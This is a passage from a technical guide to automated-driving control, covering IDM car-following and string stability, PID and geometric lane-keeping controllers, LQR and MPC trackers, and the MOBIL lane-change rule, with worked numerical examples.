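That loop also clips the deceleration at 6 m/s², which changes the model more seriously. Albeaik and colleagues show that with this limit a solution always exists, but the follower can drive through its leader. If a car at 20 m/s detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead, it must brake at 6.7 m/s² to stop in time. Limited to 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. Simulators such as SUMO and Aimsun also clip extreme values, so their output may not solve the published equations, and proofs about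 those equations may not apply to it. Real brakes impose the same limit, so a safety argument for a car has to start from the clipped model.

### A calmer response to cut-ins

To soften the IDM's overreaction to cut-ins, Kesting and colleagues add a second, more optimistic estimate, the constant-acceleration heuristic (CAH), which assumes that the leader will keep its present acceleration. It gives the highest acceleration that avoids a collision under that assumption. Let $v_l$ be the leader's speed and $u$ its acceleration, capped at $a$. If the leader will still be moving when the gap closes, the estimate is

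$$a_{\text{CAH}} = u - \frac{\max(0, \Delta v)^2}{2s}$$

If the leader will have stopped by then, which is the case when $v_l\Delta v + 2us \le 0$, the estimate is

$$a_{\text{CAH}} = \frac{u v^2}{v_l^2 - 2us}$$

If the leader is already stopped, this fraction becomes zero divided by zero, so code should use the formula for a moving leader, which gives $-v^2/(2s)$.

The heuristic cannot drive a car by itself. It gives zero acceleration whenever both cars hold the same speed, however small the gap. The enhanced IDM therefore uses it only to judge whether the ordinary IDM is overreacting. If $a_{\text{IDM}} \ge a_{\text{CAH}}$, the car uses the IDM. Otherwise it takes the difference between the two estimates, $D = a_{\text{CAH}} - a_{\text{IDM}}$, and uses

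$$a_{\text{ACC}} = c\left[a_{\text{CAH}} - b\tanh(D/b)\right] + (1-c)\,a_{\text{IDM}}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, stays between −1 and 1, so the bracket is never more than $b$ below the optimistic estimate. The "coolness factor" $c$ sets how much weight that estimate gets. At $c = 0$ the formula is the ordinary IDM. Kesting and colleagues use $c = 0.99$.

In one test, a car merges 10 metres ahead of another, with both travelling at 80 km/h. The IDM gives the following car an acceleration of −16.4 m/s², which the simulation limits to −8. The CAH gives zero, so the combined formula gives −2.1 m/s², or roughly comfortable braking. The car still loses almost as much speed, slowing to 69 km/h instead of 68.

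When the car approaches at 110 km/h instead, with the same 10-metre gap, both models brake near the limit at first. The enhanced version then eases off sooner, and its smallest gap is 4 metres instead of 5.5 metres. This case also shows why a program should clip only the final result. The raw IDM value is −215 m/s², and the formula uses 1% of it. That adds 2.1 m/s² of braking, for a total of 7.6 m/s². If the program clips the IDM value to −8 m/s² first, the total falls to 5.5 m/s².

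The calmer rule carries some risk. At 80 km/h, a car covers a 10-metre gap in 0.45 seconds. If the new leader brakes fully right after merging and the car behind takes half a second to respond, they will collide even if their brakes are equally good. The original IDM leaves this dangerous state sooner because it brakes harder. According to Kesting and colleagues, the test cars that run the enhanced model also use confidential extensions.

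### String stability

A controller that follows one leader smoothly can still disrupt the cars behind. If each car brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, a light tap on the brakes at the front becomes a stop further back. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, however long the line is.

For small disturbances, a formula can decide the question. It uses three sensitivities of the IDM's acceleration, calculated for steady following. *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) gives the condition as

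$$\frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial s} \le \frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial v}\left(\frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial \Delta v} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial v}\right)$$

The left side is the response to an extra metre of gap. The right side contains the responses to the car's own speed and to the speed difference, which are both negative, so their product is positive. A line of cars is therefore stable when each car's response to speeds is strong enough compared with its response to the gap.

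For the IDM, with $s^* = s_0 + vT$ and $s$ the equilibrium gap, the three sensitivities are

$$\frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial s} = \frac{2a s^{*2}}{s^3}, \qquad \frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial v} = -a\left[\frac{\delta v^{\delta-1}}{v_0^{\delta}} + \frac{2T s^*}{s^2}\right], \qquad \frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial \Delta v} = -\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}\,\frac{v s^*}{s^2}$$

Near standstill the condition reduces to $a \ge s_0/T^2$. The original values narrowly fail it, since $s_0/T^2$ is 0.78 m/s² and $a$ is 0.73 m/s². The highway-env defaults fail by a wider margin, since with 5-metre cars $a$ would have to be at least 4.4 m/s² and it is 3 m/s².

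Passing the low-speed test is not enough. With the original $T$, $b$ and $s_0$, a car at 10 m/s needs $a$ to be about 1.33 m/s². *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) gives a similar figure, at least 1.1 m/s², for automated cars at 11 m/s with a smaller $b$ and a $T$ of 1.6 seconds. The ACC values from Kesting and colleagues pass at 20 m/s, where the right side is 0.080 and the left 0.071. They narrowly fail at 10 m/s, where the right side is 0.153 and the left 0.163. This fits Kesting and colleagues' finding that their simulated lines were stable in nearly all situations.

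Zhou and colleagues say that $a$ affects stability most and that values above 1.5 m/s² work with nearly all plausible settings. The formula shows that a larger $b$ reduces stability, contrary to their claim that it helps. $b$ appears only in the response to the speed difference, and that response weakens as $b$ grows. With the ACC values, raising $b$ from 2 to 4 m/s² makes the model unstable at 20 m/s.

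### How delay erodes stability

The condition above assumes an instant response. In *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025) studied a simpler, linear cruise controller whose commands take effect after a delay of up to $\tau_0$. They prove that suitable gains exist whenever the time headway is longer than $2\tau_0$. If the delay is at most half a second, any headway above 1 second is therefore sufficient. They describe $2\tau_0$ as the minimum, but they don't prove that shorter headways fail.

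If the leader also transmits its acceleration by radio, the bound falls to $2\tau_0/(1+k_a)$, where $k_a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the controller gives to that signal. With $k_a$ = 0.5 and the same delay, 0.67 seconds is enough.

The same kind of calculation works for the IDM. With the ACC parameter values at 20 m/s, the model loses string stability once every input is delayed by just under 1 second. At 10 m/s there is no margin for delay.

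Delay can also make a single car's control unstable. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) examined 334 sets of controller parameters, all stable without delay. With sensing delays of up to 0.3 seconds, some sets made the gap oscillate increasingly after a cut-in. Anticipating several vehicles ahead can compensate for delay. In the simulations of *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, it kept lines of cars of any length stable with reaction times of up to 1.5 seconds.

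### Road tests of commercial cruise control

Carmakers do not generally publish their control laws, so researchers have to infer them from how the cars behave. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car followed set speed patterns, such as dropping from 55 to 49 mph and holding that speed for 30 seconds, while the test car followed on ACC. The researchers then fitted this model to each car at its shortest and longest following settings:

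$$\dot v = k_1\left[s(t-\tau) - \eta - t_h v\right] + k_2\left[v_l(t-\tau) - v\right]$$

The car-following model has a gain $k_1$ for the gap error, a gain $k_2$ for the speed difference, a time gap $t_h$, a standstill gap $\eta$ and a sensing delay $\tau$. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

A road test confirmed the result. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph on their shortest following setting, and the lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last one slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the system's minimum speed of 25 mph, and its driver had to take over. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

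Delay is not the main cause in these fits. Without any delay, the stability condition for this model is

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2 k_2 t_h \ge 2$$

and none of the 14 fitted settings reaches even 0.9. The cars responded too weakly to speed differences. Their $k_2$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.34 per second, whereas a car with a two-second gap would need about 0.5. The IDM with the ACC values has a corresponding sensitivity of 0.46 at 20 m/s. Korbmacher and colleagues likewise conclude that makers favour individual comfort and smooth driving, at the price of slow responses.

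Other tests mostly agree. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had already found a 2015 luxury electric car unstable at both settings, although it could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. Korbmacher and colleagues' review covers several more:

- In Sweden in 2020, researchers tested five cars from four makers and measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, with clear string instability.
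- In Hungary in 2021, a test of ten cars gave the same result.
- Seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads in 2019, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable to continue safely.
- OpenACC, a database that combines several such experiments, shows instability at short time gaps and better stability at long ones.

In early simulations, by contrast, Treiber and Helbing found that congestion almost disappeared when 20% of cars used a suitable IDM-based ACC. Unlike the cars on sale, the simulated cars had settings chosen to stabilise traffic. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues caution that they did not compare ACC with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances.

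### What the formula does not see

Tuning cannot make up for information missing from the IDM's inputs, which include the gap and speed difference for only one leader. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the IDM in a system that takes over from a learned planner in dangerous situations. They identify the single fixed leader as a central limitation, so their system first plans a path around obstacles, then adds other road users along that path as possible leaders.

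Without such an addition, a cyclist about to swerve in or a car drifting over from the next lane has no effect until other software selects it as the leader. By then the gap may already be too small. The software can also select the wrong leader. On a bend, the vehicle straight ahead may be in the neighbouring lane, so the car may brake for it while ignoring a stopped vehicle in its own lane.

A missed detection is worse than a noisy one, because the formula then calculates acceleration as if the road were empty. With the ACC values, a car following at 20 m/s would start accelerating at 1.2 m/s². If the leader held its speed, after two seconds the car would be 2.4 metres closer to it and travelling 2.4 m/s faster.

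The formula also has no input for grip. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 200 metres to stop. With the ACC values and a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead, the IDM would still accelerate at 0.4 m/s². Lowering $b$ and $v_0$ would make it brake earlier, but another part of the system has to detect the ice and change them.

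## Steering along a lane with a PID controller

The IDM controls only speed and spacing, so a car that uses it needs a separate rule for steering. That rule is often a PID controller, which was common in industry long before self-driving cars. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers used PID feedback.

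### The three terms

Let $e$ be the car's sideways distance from its line, or cross-track error. It is positive when the car is to the left, and steering angles to the left are positive too. The PID law for the steering angle is

$$\delta = -K_p\,e - K_d\,\dot e - K_i\int e\,dt$$

A program runs this once per time step $T_s$. Adib Yaghmaie (2023), in *Lecture 8*, replaces the integral with a running sum and the derivative with a difference:

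$$s_k = s_{k-1} + T_s e_k, \qquad \delta_k = -\left[K_p e_k + K_i s_k + K_d\, \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}\right]$$

The kinematic bicycle model shows what each term does. Near a straight line, with small angles, steering sets the car's sideways acceleration:

$$\ddot e = \frac{v^2}{L}\,\delta$$

With the proportional term alone, this is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The car steers back towards the line but is still moving sideways when it gets there, so it crosses the line and repeats the movement on the other side. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and $K_p$ = 0.02 rad/m, a car at 10 m/s weaves once every 7.4 seconds and never settles, and any delay makes the weave grow.

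The derivative term damps the car's sideways motion by reducing the steering while the car is already moving towards the line. With $K_d$ = 0.03 rad·s/m and no delay, a car that starts 1 metre off overshoots the line by about 8 centimetres and then settles.

The integral term removes errors that would otherwise persist. If the front wheels sit 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) to the left of where the software places them, the other two terms leave the car permanently 25 centimetres off its line, because they only produce the missing correction at that much error. The integral keeps growing until it supplies the 0.005 radians, and the error falls to zero.

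### Why the gains must fall with speed

Steering responds late because the camera, the computer and the steering motor each add some delay, plausibly 0.2 seconds in total. On the one-tenth-scale car in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (Saeed, Saleh and colleagues, 2026), the steering servo alone has a time constant of 0.16 seconds.

Engineers measure how much delay a feedback loop can take by its phase margin. If the car weaves gently and each correction arrives late enough, the correction pushes the car the way it is already going and the weave grows. The phase margin is the remaining distance from that point, in degrees, where one full weave is 360. To calculate it for a delay $\tau$, first find the frequency $\omega$ at which the loop returns a disturbance at its original size:

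$$\frac{v^2}{L}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{K_p^2 + K_d^2\omega^2}}{\omega^2} = 1, \qquad \text{margin} = \arctan\frac{K_d\,\omega}{K_p} - \omega\tau$$

At 10 m/s, the example gains give $\omega$ = 1.22 rad/s and a margin of 61 − 14 = 47 degrees, so the loop could take another 0.68 seconds of delay before becoming unstable. At 20 m/s the margin is 32 degrees, enough for only 0.13 seconds of extra delay. The margin reaches zero at about 26 m/s, and at 30 m/s it is −25 degrees, so the car's swings grow until it leaves the lane. The controller is the same at every speed, but the same steering angle produces nine times as much sideways acceleration at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s, so the loop reacts much faster while the delay stays at 0.2 seconds.

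The usual fix is to scale both gains by $1/v^2$. At 30 m/s they become 0.0022 rad/m and 0.0033 rad·s/m, and the margin is 47 degrees again. The car then returns to its line in the same time as at 10 m/s but travels three times as far. Scaling also helps at low speed, where the fixed gains provide too little damping, with a margin of 30 degrees at 5 m/s. Tyre slip, which the kinematic model ignores, weakens and delays a real car's response at speed, so these figures are a starting point for tests.

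### Tuning

The best-known tuning method, Ziegler–Nichols, starts with the proportional term alone. The engineer raises $K_p$ until the system oscillates steadily, then calculates all three gains from that value and the period of the oscillation. The method does not suit lane keeping, because a car steered by proportional control with any delay is unstable at every gain.

It works better to choose the response first. For a natural frequency $\omega_n$ and a damping ratio $\zeta$, the gains are

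$$K_p = \frac{\omega_n^2 L}{v^2}, \qquad K_d = \frac{2\zeta\omega_n L}{v^2}$$

The example gains correspond to $\omega_n$ = 0.85 rad/s and $\zeta$ = 0.63 at 10 m/s. The engineer then measures the real delay, checks the margin across the speed range, and adds the integral term last. The simulator SMARTS automates the first step by calculating its lateral gains from the desired response and the target speed. Many teams still tune by hand. The *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes how a student team adjusted its gains over repeated runs while watching live plots of overshoot, settling time and stability at speed.

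Gains have units, so they rarely transfer from one program to another. CommonRoad's *PID*, for instance, has default lateral gains of 0.05 and 0.1, and it outputs a steering rate in radians per second. A controller that outputs a steering angle would steer the car differently with the same gains.

### Bends

On a bend of radius $R$, the front wheels must stay turned by about $L/R$. For a 200-metre radius, that is 2.8/200 = 0.014 radians. If only the proportional term steers the car, the car must be 0.014/0.02 = 0.7 metres outside its line to produce this angle. A car 1.9 metres wide has only 0.8 metres on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. Scaling the gains with speed increases the error. At 30 m/s, even a gentle bend with a 1,000-metre radius leaves an error of 1.3 metres.

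An integral term can remove the error, but slowly. With $K_i$ = 0.005 rad/(m·s), it must first accumulate 2.8 metre-seconds of error, equivalent to an error of 0.7 metres lasting four seconds. When the road straightens, the accumulated steering pushes the car off the line on the other side. The integral term also reduces the phase margin at 10 m/s from 47 degrees to 43.

The map or the planner contains the curvature, so a feedforward term can supply the steering angle $\arctan(L/R)$. The driver model in Eclipse's *algorithm lateral* uses the road's curvature up to 8 metres ahead for this purpose, and Eclipse adds separate steering angles for lateral deviation and heading error. CommonRoad adds the planner's own steering rate to the PID output. The integral term then only has to correct the feedforward term's errors, such as omitting the extra steering a car needs when its tyres slip.

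### Other ways to measure the error

The controller can also use heading error, $\psi_e$, the angle between the car and the line. Heading error is not enough by itself, because it is zero when the car drives parallel to the line but one metre away from it. It is useful alongside cross-track error because cross-track error changes at a rate of $v\sin\psi_e$, so a controller that measures heading can compute the derivative term without differentiating cross-track error.

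Many controllers under learned planners use the angle to a look-ahead point instead, a point on the planned path some distance $d$ in front of the car. For small angles on a straight road, that angle is

$$\alpha \approx -\left(\frac{e}{d} + \psi_e\right)$$

A proportional controller with gain $K$ on this angle therefore behaves like one with gains $K/d$ on cross-track error and $K/v$ on its derivative. Both gains fall as speed rises if $d$ grows with speed. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, made $d$ grow with speed when they adapted the learned planner TransFuser++ to faster roads. They set $d = 0.098v + 0.192$, with $v$ in km/h, which gives 3.7 metres at 36 km/h and 7.2 metres at 72 km/h. The controller uses the nearest predicted point below that distance. This allows tight turns at low speed and keeps the steering steady at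 high speed.

CommonRoad simulates the car half a second ahead and uses its lateral offset at the end of the simulation as the PID controller's error, which compensates for some of the delay.

### Position first, then heading

Highway simulators commonly nest two proportional controllers. The outer one turns the lateral error into a heading, and the inner one turns the car to that heading. In HighwayEnv's version, the outer controller calculates

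$$v_{\text{lat}} = -K_{\text{lat}}\, e, \qquad \psi_r = \psi_L + \arcsin\frac{v_{\text{lat}}}{v}$$

where $v_{\text{lat}}$ is the desired sideways speed, $\psi_L$ the lane's heading slightly ahead and $\psi_r$ the heading to aim for. The inner controller calculates a turning rate from the car's heading $\psi$ and converts it into a steering angle for a car of length $l$:

$$\dot\psi_r = K_\psi(\psi_r - \psi), \qquad \beta = \arcsin\frac{l\,\dot\psi_r}{2v}, \qquad \delta = \arctan(2\tan\beta)$$

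The last step comes from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*. The documentation omits this step and uses $\delta$ for the result of the arcsine, so a program that copied it would turn the car about half as fast as intended. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) omit the same step in *Driving Tasks Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making of Autonomous Vehicles*.

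The two divisions by $v$ do the gain scaling automatically. For small angles, and ignoring the small sideslip angle $\beta$ in the car's motion, the equations combine into

$$\ddot e + K_\psi\,\dot e + K_\psi K_{\text{lat}}\, e = 0$$

Speed no longer appears. This also explains why HighwayEnv describes the design as a proportional-derivative controller, although neither part contains a derivative. The code uses $K_{\text{lat}}$ = 1/0.6 and $K_\psi$ = 1/0.2 per second, which gives a quick, well-damped return to the lane. It limits the heading correction to 45 degrees. It also reads the lane's heading 0.1 seconds ahead, which leaves an error of only a few centimetres on the 200-metre bend at 10 m/s.

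These gains suit a simulator whose steering responds immediately. With a 0.2-second delay, the phase margin would be only 12 degrees at every speed, so a team moving to a real car should expect to lower the gains.

In a typical use, the learned planner in *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) picks an acceleration of −5, 0 or 5 m/s² once a second, and a nested controller of this kind does all the steering. The same controller can also change lanes if the reference line is moved to the new lane.

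### Windup, noise and saturation

Integral windup happens when the integral accumulates an error that steering cannot correct at the time. Suppose a car waits 20 seconds at a red light, half a metre to the left of its line. With $K_i$ = 0.005, the integral term reaches 0.05 radians, five times the proportional term. When the light turns green, the car steers hard to the right, crosses its line and stays on the far side until the opposite error has cancelled the integral. To prevent this, the controller can stop integrating when the car is stationary or the steering is at its limit, or it can cap the integral.

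The derivative term amplifies noise. If the position estimate jumps by 2 centimetres between two steps of 10 milliseconds, the calculated rate is 2 m/s and the steering command jumps by 0.06 radians, four times the angle needed for the 200-metre bend. A low-pass filter smooths this but adds lag, and one with a time constant of 0.1 seconds reduces the phase margin by about 5 degrees at 10 m/s. A new path from the planner, shifted sideways by 20 centimetres, causes an even larger spike. Calculating the rate from speed and heading error avoids both problems.

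Windup protection and care with the derivative are both old practices. According to the textbook chapter *Implementation*, engineers who built analogue controllers included anti-windup as a "trick" and also took the derivative of the measured output instead of the error.

Saturation means that the command exceeds what the car can do. The tyres usually set a tighter limit than the steering rack. At 30 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² corresponds to a steering angle of only 0.7 degrees. The 60-degree limit in highway-env's code therefore offers no protection at motorway speed. The function below combines these measures:

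```python
def steer_step(e, heading_error, curvature, v, trim, dt):
    scale = (10.0 / max(v, 5.0))**2
    feedback = scale * (Kp * e + Kd * v * sin(heading_error))
    wanted = atan(L * curvature) - feedback - trim

    limit = atan(4.0 * L / max(v, 5.0)**2)
    steer = max(-limit, min(limit, wanted))

    if v > 1.0 and steer == wanted:
        trim += scale * Ki * e * dt
    return steer, trim
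```

The variable `trim` holds the integral as an angle, so a correction for misaligned wheels stays the same when the speed changes. A recording of the steering angle and the cross-track error is usually enough to tell the faults apart:

| What the recording shows | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| a weave that appears and grows at high speed | gains too high for the delay | scale gains with $1/v^2$ |
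| a slow weave at low speed | too little damping | raise $K_d$ |
| an error to the outside of every bend | missing curvature term | add feedforward |
| the same offset on every straight | misaligned wheels or sloping road | add a small $K_i$ |
| a long overshoot after a stop | windup | freeze or cap the integral |
| rapid jitter while the car's path stays smooth | noise in the derivative | use heading error |
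| a spike at each planner update | jumps in the reference line | use heading error, smooth the path |
| a flat top while the error keeps growing | saturation | slow down before the bend |

In the example with fixed gains, the weave at the 26 m/s limit has a period of 0.85 seconds, far shorter than that of the weave caused by poor damping at low speed.

### How the Bench2Drive controller follows waypoints

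Bench2Drive's standard controller turns a planner's waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives its settings. The controller first calculates the desired speed by taking the average distance between neighbouring waypoints and multiplying it by ten, because the waypoints are a tenth of a second apart. Waypoints 45 centimetres apart therefore give a desired speed of 4.5 m/s.

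For steering, it aims at a waypoint about 4 metres ahead. A PID controller with gains of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3 acts on the angle to that point, and the program clips the output to the simulator's full steering range of −1 to 1. The controller keeps only the last 40 errors, or two seconds at CARLA's 20 steps a second, which limits windup.

A second PID controller, with gains of 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0, sets the throttle. It clips the speed error at 0.25 m/s and the throttle at 0.75. The proportional term alone reaches the throttle limit once the car is 0.15 m/s too slow, so the throttle is mostly at its limit or closed. The car brakes if the desired speed is below 0.4 m/s or the actual speed is more than 1.1 times the desired speed. At a desired speed of 4.5 m/s, the car coasts between 4.5 and 4.95 m/s and brakes above that.

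Averaging the waypoints discards the timing of a plan. If a car at 5 m/s receives a plan to slow evenly to a stop, the plan's average speed is 2.5 m/s. The car is moving at twice that speed, so it brakes immediately instead of slowing gradually.

The controller also cuts the throttle above 5 m/s (18 km/h). At that speed the aim point, 4 metres ahead, is 0.8 seconds away, which is comfortable. At 20 m/s it would be 0.2 seconds away, no more than the delay in the earlier example. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the controller can also replace the model's steering with an angle towards the route's next target point. This replacement affects what the benchmark measures.

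### Pure pursuit and Stanley

Pure pursuit steers along the circular arc that joins the rear axle to a look-ahead point:

$$\delta = \arctan\frac{2L\sin\alpha}{d}$$

It is a proportional controller on the look-ahead angle whose gain comes from geometry. On a steady bend, $\sin\alpha$ equals $d/(2R)$ and the formula gives exactly $\arctan(L/R)$, so the 0.7-metre error disappears without a separate curvature term. The only setting is the look-ahead distance, which *A Scaled Three-Vehicle Platooning Platform* (2026) makes proportional to speed. The paper reports that a long distance gives smooth steering but cuts corners, while a short one is more accurate but can oscillate. In the bicycle model with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the look-ahead point must be at least 0.38 seconds ahead for the loop to be stable, and about 1.4 seconds ahead for a 47-degree phase margin.

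The Stanley controller measures cross-track error $e_f$ at the front axle and adds a position correction to the heading error:

$$\delta = -\psi_e - \arctan\frac{k\,e_f}{v}$$

This points the front wheels towards the line. For small errors, the front axle approaches the line at a rate $\dot e_f = -k e_f$, whatever the speed. The Auriga team preferred this controller to plain PID for lane following because it adapts to speed and oscillated less when the car drove fast. The PID controller had fixed gains, and scaling those gains with speed would remove much of the advantage.

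Stanley is sensitive to delay because it responds to heading error at full strength at every speed. With $k$ = 1 per second and a 0.2-second delay, the bicycle model becomes unstable above about 17 m/s. In an earlier comparison that Saeed and colleagues summarise, Stanley was slightly more accurate than the other controllers on a full-size car, but in simulation it became unstable above 25 km/h with its low-speed settings. Passengers also found its quick steering movements unsafe.

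*The Autonomous Software Stack of the FRED-003C* (2025) compares Stanley and pure pursuit in simulated laps of a student racing track. Stanley's typical (root-mean-square) error was 7.5 centimetres and its largest was 24 centimetres, compared with 37 and 105 centimetres for pure pursuit. Pure pursuit was still half a second faster per lap because it cut the corners, which helps in a race but is dangerous when a car has to stay in its lane.

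Pure pursuit works better on rough paths because it steers toward one distant point, so small kinks before that point don't affect it. Stanley suits smooth paths, moderate speeds and fast steering. Both need little computation. On the small onboard computer that Saeed and colleagues used, each steering calculation took less than half a millisecond on average.

### LQR and model predictive control

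The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) of nuPlan and HUGSIM needs a model of the car to calculate its gains. Applied to $\ddot e = (v^2/L)\delta$ with fixed weights on error and steering effort, it keeps $K_p$ constant and sets

$$K_d = \sqrt{\frac{2K_pL}{v^2}}$$

For $K_p$ = 0.02, this gives 0.033 at 10 m/s, close to the hand-picked value, and 0.011 at 30 m/s. With a 0.2-second delay, the car at 30 m/s is stable but has only 20 degrees of margin. The engineer can restore the rest of the margin by penalising steering more heavily at high speed or by including the delay in the model. LQR makes sense when a team has a measured model of its car and a wide range of speeds to cover. Direct evidence is limited, however. The one comparison with LQR that Saeed and colleagues describe used a passenger car at just 10 km/h, and the number of trials was not reported.

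Model predictive control (MPC) simulates many steering and pedal sequences over the next few seconds, picks the best, applies its first step and starts again. It can brake before a bend and respect limits on grip and steering rate, which the other methods handle only by clipping their commands. It needs far more computation and a reference that is reliable for that whole period.

Learned planners often fail to provide that. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared trackers on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The PID controller was the one from TransFuser++, not the benchmark's default, and the learned controller was a neural network trained together with its planner.

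| Tracker | Planner | Driving Score | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Mean lateral offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | trained alone | 83.3 | 16.4 | 0.159 |
| MPC | trained alone | 79.6 | 10.9 | 0.220 |
| PID | trained with the controller | 83.8 | 16.7 | 0.126 |
| learned | trained with the controller | 86.7 | 8.9 | 0.100 |

MPC drove more smoothly than PID but followed the path less accurately and failed more often when overtaking. Wang and colleagues attribute these problems to MPC's two-second horizon, which included the distant, noisy part of the planned route. The PID controller used only a nearby point, so errors further along the route did not affect its steering, but it drove abruptly, with the throttle fully open 82% of the time. The learned controller avoided both sensitivity to distant noise and abrupt driving by training on the planner's actual output, but its weights cannot be checked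 with a margin calculation like the one above.

Computation time can also change how controllers rank. Saeed and colleagues cite a test on a one-tenth-scale racing car in which two predictive controllers beat pure pursuit in simulation but lost to it on the real vehicle, because their calculations delayed the steering. MPC is worth the extra computation when the car must work near its limits, the path is reliable and the computer is fast enough. In Saeed and colleagues' own 60 runs, the rankings of three geometric controllers did carry over from simulation to hardware, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.94. The effect of changing the planner carried over much less well, so a tracker still needs a hardware test with the planner it will follow.

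## Changing lanes

A lane change starts with a decision about whether to move into a particular gap now, given the cars ahead and behind in both lanes. The steering controller then shifts the car sideways by about 3.5 metres over several seconds. According to *A Hybrid Submicroscopic-Microscopic Traffic Flow Simulation Framework*, traffic simulators mostly model the decision, so a team that borrows a rule from one still has to implement the sideways movement.

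### The MOBIL rule

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published the best-known decision rule, MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), in 2007. It uses the IDM instead of a separate gap formula, calculating each affected car's acceleration once for the present situation and once as if the ego vehicle were already in the new lane.

The safety test concerns the new follower, the car that would end up behind the ego vehicle. Its acceleration after the change, $\tilde a_n$, must satisfy

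$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) set $b_{\text{safe}}$ at about 4 m/s² in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. The Farama Foundation's highway-env code uses 2 m/s².

If the change passes, an incentive test determines whether it is worthwhile. Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, write it as

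$$\tilde a_e - a_e + p\left[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\right] > a_{\text{th}}$$

where $e$ is the ego vehicle, $n$ the new follower and $o$ the old one, and the tilde marks accelerations after the change. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the other drivers' gains and losses count. The threshold $a_{\text{th}}$ prevents changes for a trivial gain.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 22 m/s. With the original IDM values, it brakes at 0.67 m/s². The next lane is empty ahead, so the ego vehicle would accelerate at 0.50 m/s² there, a gain of 1.17 m/s². But a car in that lane is 50 metres behind, travelling at 27 m/s. Changing lanes would make that car brake at 1.00 m/s² instead of accelerating at 0.42 m/s², a loss of 1.42 m/s². If nobody is behind the ego vehicle in its present lane, then with highway-env's threshold of 0.2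 m/s², it changes lanes only if its politeness $p$ is below about 0.7.

The old follower's term can also make a slow driver move over for a faster one behind. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes this as a "pushy" driver inducing the car ahead to change lanes. Kesting and colleagues saw realistic behaviour with $p$ of 0.2 or more, but highway-env sets $p$ to zero by default, so its cars never move over just to let a learned planner past. For automated cars, *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which high politeness improved both safety and traffic flow.

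### What the braking limit buys and costs

The safety test can be very strict. Let the ego vehicle do 25 m/s and the new follower 30 m/s, with a gap of 25 metres between them. The original IDM values give

$$s^* = 2 + 48 + \frac{30 \times 5}{2\sqrt{0.73 \times 1.67}} = 118 \text{ m}$$

$$\tilde a_n = 0.73\left[1 - 0.9^4 - \left(\frac{118}{25}\right)^2\right] \approx -16 \text{ m/s}^2$$

A limit of 4 m/s² rules out the lane change, even though the follower could avoid contact by braking at $5^2/(2 \times 25)$ = 0.5 m/s² if the ego vehicle held its speed.

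The caution matters if the ego vehicle has to brake after moving in. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the follower needs an extra 23 metres to stop because it is faster, plus 30 metres for every second it takes to react. A 25-metre gap therefore leaves it 0.07 seconds to react. The smallest gap that passes the test at these speeds is 49 metres, which leaves almost 0.9 seconds. That is close to the human reaction time of about 1 second that Kesting and colleagues give.

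The test mainly hinders moves into a faster lane. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, a gap of 17 metres passes, and such gaps are common in ordinary traffic. Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving*, call rule-based lane changing conservative and warn that it may impede traffic. But the test is too lax when the follower is slower. If the follower is travelling at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle at 25 m/s, a gap of less than 1 metre passes, so a real car also needs a minimum gap.

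A team could lift the veto by predicting the follower's braking with the enhanced IDM, which gives −2.3 m/s² in the example. That is within a limit of 4 m/s² but exceeds highway-env's stricter one. However, the follower would still have only 0.07 seconds to react if the ego vehicle braked hard. It is better for the ego vehicle to speed up before changing lanes. If it first reaches 30 m/s in its own lane, a gap of 21 metres is enough to avoid the veto.

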